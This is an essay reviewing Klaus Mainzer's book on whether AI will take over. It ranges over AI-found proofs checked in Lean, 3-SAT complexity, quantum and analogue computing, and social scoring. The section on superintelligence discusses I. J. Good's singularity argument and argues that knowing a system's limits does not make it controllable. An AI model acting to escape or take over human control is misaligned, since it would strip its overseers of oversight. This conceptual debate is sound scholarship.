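The main obstacle to formal proof was long the labour it required, much of which AI now does. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Four years earlier, Mainzer and Kahle had doubted that AI would ever find solutions the way mathematicians do, though they did not rule it out.

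People can trust a result proved this way without knowing how the model found it. The model is still a black box, but Lean, a proof assistant like Coq, checks each step of the proof by fixed rules. Readers only have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about, which is the problem of specification again.

Mainzer's remark that the known methods for propositional logic need exponential time is now out of date. Many computer scientists thought this was unavoidable, relying on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of whether a formula made of clauses with at most three literals (plain or negated letters) can be true. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).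 Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For n letters, the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n, so the algorithm eventually beats every exponential one. The result extends to all of propositional logic because a computer can convert any propositional formula into a 3-SAT formula with only a proportional increase in length. The new running time may still be far too long in practice, and whether a polynomial one is possible remains open.

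The remark still holds for resolution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved a similar result for almost all random three-literal formulas with enough clauses. Both results concern the length of the shortest resolution proof and do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect them. On such formulas, the new algorithms must do something that resolution cannot simulate in a reasonable number of steps.

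## Superintelligence, responsibility and the answer to the title question

Mainzer answers the title question in his introduction without giving a date. In a passage that the second edition keeps from the first, he reports that people in Silicon Valley believe they can predict a "singularity", a moment from which AI will replace humans. He neither endorses this prediction nor makes his own. The English edition is less clear on this point because it omits the claim to predict the singularity and mentions only a belief "in a singularity". Section 10.4 discusses the singularity over eleven pages, but it is behind Springer's paywall, so it remains unclear whether Mainzer gives a date there.

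Mainzer answers the title question with two demands rather than a date. A superintelligence would still be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics, and he concludes that people need basic research across disciplines to keep the algorithms from getting out of hand. He also wants people to consider exactly what they are developing AI for, so that it proves itself as a service.

The preface suggests another answer, that the takeover began years ago, if a takeover means that people hand one task after another to networks they could no longer do without. It opens with the claim that AI "has long dominated our lives" and gives phones, power grids and traffic systems as examples. In *Vom Anthropozän zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, Mainzer (2020) asks whether a new epoch has already begun in which AI increasingly determines the fate of the planet on its own.

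### What the laws of logic and physics rule out

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a singularity in 1965. A machine that is better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same again. Suppose the first such machine needs two years to design a successor twice as fast, the successor needs one year, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

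and by then there would have been infinitely many generations. Mainzer's premise does rule this out, since physics does not let a design step take arbitrarily little time. But after ten generations the machine would be 1,024 times as fast as the first, and slightly less than four years would have passed. The premise excludes the infinity and leaves the takeover possible.

By Rice's theorem, a superintelligence could have no general method for checking the behavior of every program it might write, including its possible successors. Like human engineers, it would have to keep to designs it can verify.

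Foresight also has limits, so even a superintelligence could not plan a society's future in detail. In the book's opening scene, the narrator's self-driving car passes stressed speeders, and he reflects that people are "chaotic systems". In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more exact extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

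None of this keeps people ahead of machines. Nobody has solved chess, but chess programs have been beating world champions for about two decades, because a player only has to be better than the opponent. The same holds in business, research and war.

Mainzer's texts contain a fairly good reply. He accepts that people share the limits. In the English foreword, he adds that human intelligence proved the logical foundations of computing, and that only someone who knows them can judge what AI will do to society. On this reading, the premise is meant to help people understand machines that may well be faster than they are. His working definition also helps, because it does not imply a single moment when machines overtake people.

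Mainzer's argument that machines have limits is a good answer to people who expect an all-powerful machine, but it does not show that machines can be controlled. A person who understands a system's limits perfectly may still be unable to stop it when it acts well within them.

Landgrebe and Smith draw a much stronger conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They also rely on mathematics and physics, but add that the human mind is a complex system that nobody can model well enough to reproduce on a computer. Mainzer's introduction contains an objection to this. Engineers learned to fly once they understood aerodynamics, and built jets that work quite differently from birds. A machine might likewise surpass people without reproducing a mind, so Mainzer cannot share the confidence of Landgrebe and Smith.

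### Quantum and analogue computers

The new section 10.3 is about quantum computers. According to Staskiv's (2021) Ukrainian review of the English edition, *Еволюція штучного інтелекту на тлі прогресу комп’ютерних наук та інженерії*, the section's main claims are that quantum computers could reduce the energy that intelligent systems need and make practically unsolvable problems solvable by turning exponential computing times into polynomial ones.

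Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary ones. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that factors large numbers in polynomial time, which no known classical method does. But for a blind search through all possibilities, the best quantum method only halves the exponent. Searching the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of 300 true-or-false letters would still take about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, far too many for any computer. An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly, so a quantum computer cannot decide anything that is undecidable for ordinary ones. Section 10.3 therefore adds a point about speed but does not change the first edition's argument about logical limits.

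Analogue computers are a more serious problem for that argument. In his 2025 chapter on the limits of AI, Mainzer writes that some limits of digital computing can in theory be overcome, and he uses neural networks to show how. Simple networks whose weights are whole numbers can do no more than finite automata. Networks that feed their signals back into themselves can do whatever a digital computer can if their weights are fractions. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1994 that such networks can compute things no digital computer can if their weights may be any real numbers, including those with infinitely many decimal places.

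A single network weight could encode which computer programs eventually stop. If all programs are numbered, the weight's first binary digit is 1 if program 1 stops and 0 if it doesn't, the second digit does the same for program 2, and so on. A network that could read this weight exactly would solve Turing's halting problem. But someone would have to know the answers to set the weight, and reading its thousandth digit would require hardware accurate to one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 2⁶⁰. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, with ordinary kinds of noise, such analogue networks are no more powerful than finite automata.

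Mainzer is more hopeful and thinks that brain-like hardware, such as circuits with memristors (resistors whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them), makes a practical version possible. Such hardware may well save energy. But if he were right about computability, a superintelligence built on it would escape some of the logical limits he relies on in the book. The noise in real circuits makes that unlikely, so his original conclusion still holds, though it rests more on physics than on logic.

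### Decisions and institutions

Section 11.2 is about three pages long and Section 11.3 about five. Section 11.2 is titled "Deciding Under Incomplete Information", a situation in which the limits of data matter more than the limits of logic. In the history chapter, Mainzer notes that people make mistakes and give approximate answers, that this sometimes helps them find their way in unclear situations, and that a machine should be able to do the same.

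A car in fog shows what such a decision requires. Suppose its software estimates a probability p that a shape ahead is a person. Let b be the cost of braking hard for nothing, which may cause a rear-end collision, and C the cost of hitting someone. Braking is the better choice when

p × C > b, or p > b/C.

If the programmer counts hitting a person as a thousand times worse than braking for nothing, the car brakes when the probability that a person is in the way reaches 0.1 per cent. If the factor is a hundred, the threshold is 1 per cent. Better sensors and causal models improve the estimate of this probability, but they cannot determine the factor, which is a value judgement that somebody has to make and answer for.

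Section 11.3 is titled "How Secure Are Human Institutions?", a fair question after a chapter of doubts about networks. Mainzer's examples of software failure in his 2019 lecture at the Catholic Academy included a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the Ariane 5 rocket that exploded in 1996. Both were also institutional failures. The maker of the radiation machine, the Therac-25, had left out the hardware locks of an earlier model and at first assured hospitals that an overdose was impossible. The Ariane engineers reused guidance software from the previous rocket without testing it on the new one's faster flight path. A proof might have caught the faulty code, but in both cases people had decided that no further check was necessary.

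### Social scoring and European values

Chapter 12 extends the question of who decides to states. The first half covers China's "social score" and the New Silk Road, the country's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, and the second covers the global competition of value systems. The 2019 lecture is a good guide to how Mainzer saw these matters at the time.

Mainzer described two rivals to Europe. In his view, Silicon Valley's technology companies ultimately prioritize a successful business model, even when they build networks in poorer countries, which they do on their own terms. China, in his account, wants the fastest supercomputers and the most powerful AI because it collects and centrally evaluates data on all citizens. Its highest values are collective harmony and state security, which he considered not at all foreign to the Confucian tradition.

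Specialists on China describe social credit differently. Rogier Creemers concluded in 2018 that it was more an ecosystem of initiatives with a similar logic than a unified machine for social control, and that it remained relatively crude despite plans to use big data and AI. There was no national score for every citizen, though some towns, such as Rongcheng, gave residents points, starting at 1,000. The sanctions people felt most came from blacklists. Debtors blacklisted for ignoring a court judgment, for example, could no longer buy plane tickets. An official can maintain such a list in a database without a supercomputer. Vincent Brussee's book *Social Credit* (2023) also describes a fragmented and mostly low-tech system, much of it aimed at companies.

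The appeal to Confucius is also doubtful. In an online survey of more than 2,200 Chinese people, Genia Kostka found in 2019 that about 80 per cent approved of social credit systems. Approval was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents, partly, she argued, because they hoped the systems would make up for weak regulation. People in an authoritarian state may be careful about what they tell a pollster, but fear of fraud explains the approval at least as well as Confucian ideas of harmony do.

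Mainzer's worry about freedom fits the police system in Xinjiang much better than it fits a debtors' list. That system combines data on residents and flags people for investigation. He could have used it as an example, since Human Rights Watch had published an analysis of it two weeks before his lecture.

Mainzer bases his own position on the dignity of the individual, which the German constitution puts first, and on the human rights that the French Revolution proclaimed. He argues that technology must be designed with these values from early on. He rejects the usual practice of assessing a technology's consequences only after it has been developed, because by then it may be too late. He grants that nobody can plan innovation, but argues that states can set incentives for the kind they want. His model is the social market economy, in which the state sets a framework and companies compete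 within it.

Germany's coronavirus app is a good illustration, though not one that Mainzer uses. In June 2020 Mainzer wrote that the pandemic showed the need for AI to detect chains of infection. Tracing infections requires data on who met whom, which a surveillance state would also want. In April that year the German government had dropped a design that would have matched contacts on a central server, in favour of one that matched them on each person's phone. The new design could still warn people, but it gave the state no central record of contacts.

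The weak point is the word "European". If human rights belong to everyone, a Chinese debtor whom officials blacklist without a hearing has the same complaint as a German one, and Confucian tradition doesn't change that. Europeans also score people. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score can count as an automated decision under data protection law if a bank relies heavily on it. Steinbeis SIBE, a business school, describes another of Mainzer's books as treating social scoring as a challenge for business as well as politics, which is more accurate. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned both companies and states from social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

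Chapter 12 also exposes a gap in the first edition's answer, which makes service to society the ethical standard for AI. But a social score serves the officials who use it, and many of Kostka's respondents thought it served them too. The standard works only with a further rule limiting what any service may do to a person. By 2025 Mainzer had added one, naming human dignity and autonomy as the ethical orientation for AI as a "humane service".

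His concern shifted from machines replacing people to people using machines to govern. In the introduction he calls for basic research so that the algorithms do not get out of hand (*aus dem Ruder laufen*). He uses the same idiom in the lecture and again in the essay of June 2020, but there the remedy is stronger human judgement and a firmer sense of values. The earlier concern did not disappear, since he kept the section on superintelligence at about the same length.

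Mainzer also leaves a tension unresolved. If AI will decide the contest of social systems, as he writes in the German preface of 2018, a country that protects its citizens' data might lose to one that does not. He is more careful in the later foreword, where he writes that the wealth of nations depends on their power to innovate, and their way of life on how they evaluate the technology. That separates the two questions, but a country may still have to give up some wealth to keep its way of life. The description of his 2023 book on innovation, on the site of the TUM Emeriti of Excellence, recommends that Europe distinguish itself by democratic legal certainty. Investors value that, but it is hard to say whether they value it more than data.

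### Staskiv's review

Maksym Staskiv, of Lviv Polytechnic, wrote his review under the guidance of the philosopher Oksana Onyshchuk. It is mostly summary and praise. Staskiv calls the book clear and free of special formulas, but its third chapter is full of them. He also strengthens the working definition to require a system that can solve any task without outside influence, although Mainzer speaks only of degrees.

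The review is more useful on chapter 12. Staskiv quotes Mainzer's demand that researchers include ethical responsibility in the research itself, and his closing wish that Europe both lead in innovation and create an attractive social environment for AI. But Staskiv does not mention China, the subject of half the chapter.

He raises worries of his own rather than criticisms of the book. He asks whether AI will increase unemployment and discrimination, and fears that if people lose their individuality, humanity could decline or even die out. He also wonders what will happen once machines can act consciously. Mainzer would presumably answer that a machine does not need consciousness to cause problems.

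### Chatbots and generative AI

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed Mainzer's view less than one might expect. In the 2025 chapter, he calls it a stochastic machine that recombines patterns from its training texts. He concedes that it passes the Turing test in many areas, but this does little to weaken his position, since he had long objected to the test for making humans the standard.

Mainzer now concedes that chatbots simulate a large part of people's background knowledge and intuition, whereas the expert systems of the 1980s, in the book's history chapter, lack general background knowledge. He argues that if a machine can do so much of what journalists and scholars in the humanities do, much of their work must consist of recombining familiar patterns, and they will have to become more demanding to avoid being replaced.

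Mainzer was too dismissive of AI's ability to program. He writes that ChatGPT cannot write computer programs and only guesses its way through stored fragments. Even if AI does guess, Google was already using the code it produced before the chapter came out. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

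Mainzer places more hope in hardware than in larger language models. The TUM Emeriti of Excellence describe his 2026 book on complex systems as covering ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek, and as advocating a hybrid of digital and analogue technologies for efficiency and sustainability. The description of his 2025 book on brain-like computing raises the question of whether such machines open new avenues to artificial general intelligence, an AI that could match people in every field. This question is much closer to the old one about superintelligence than anything he says about ChatGPT.
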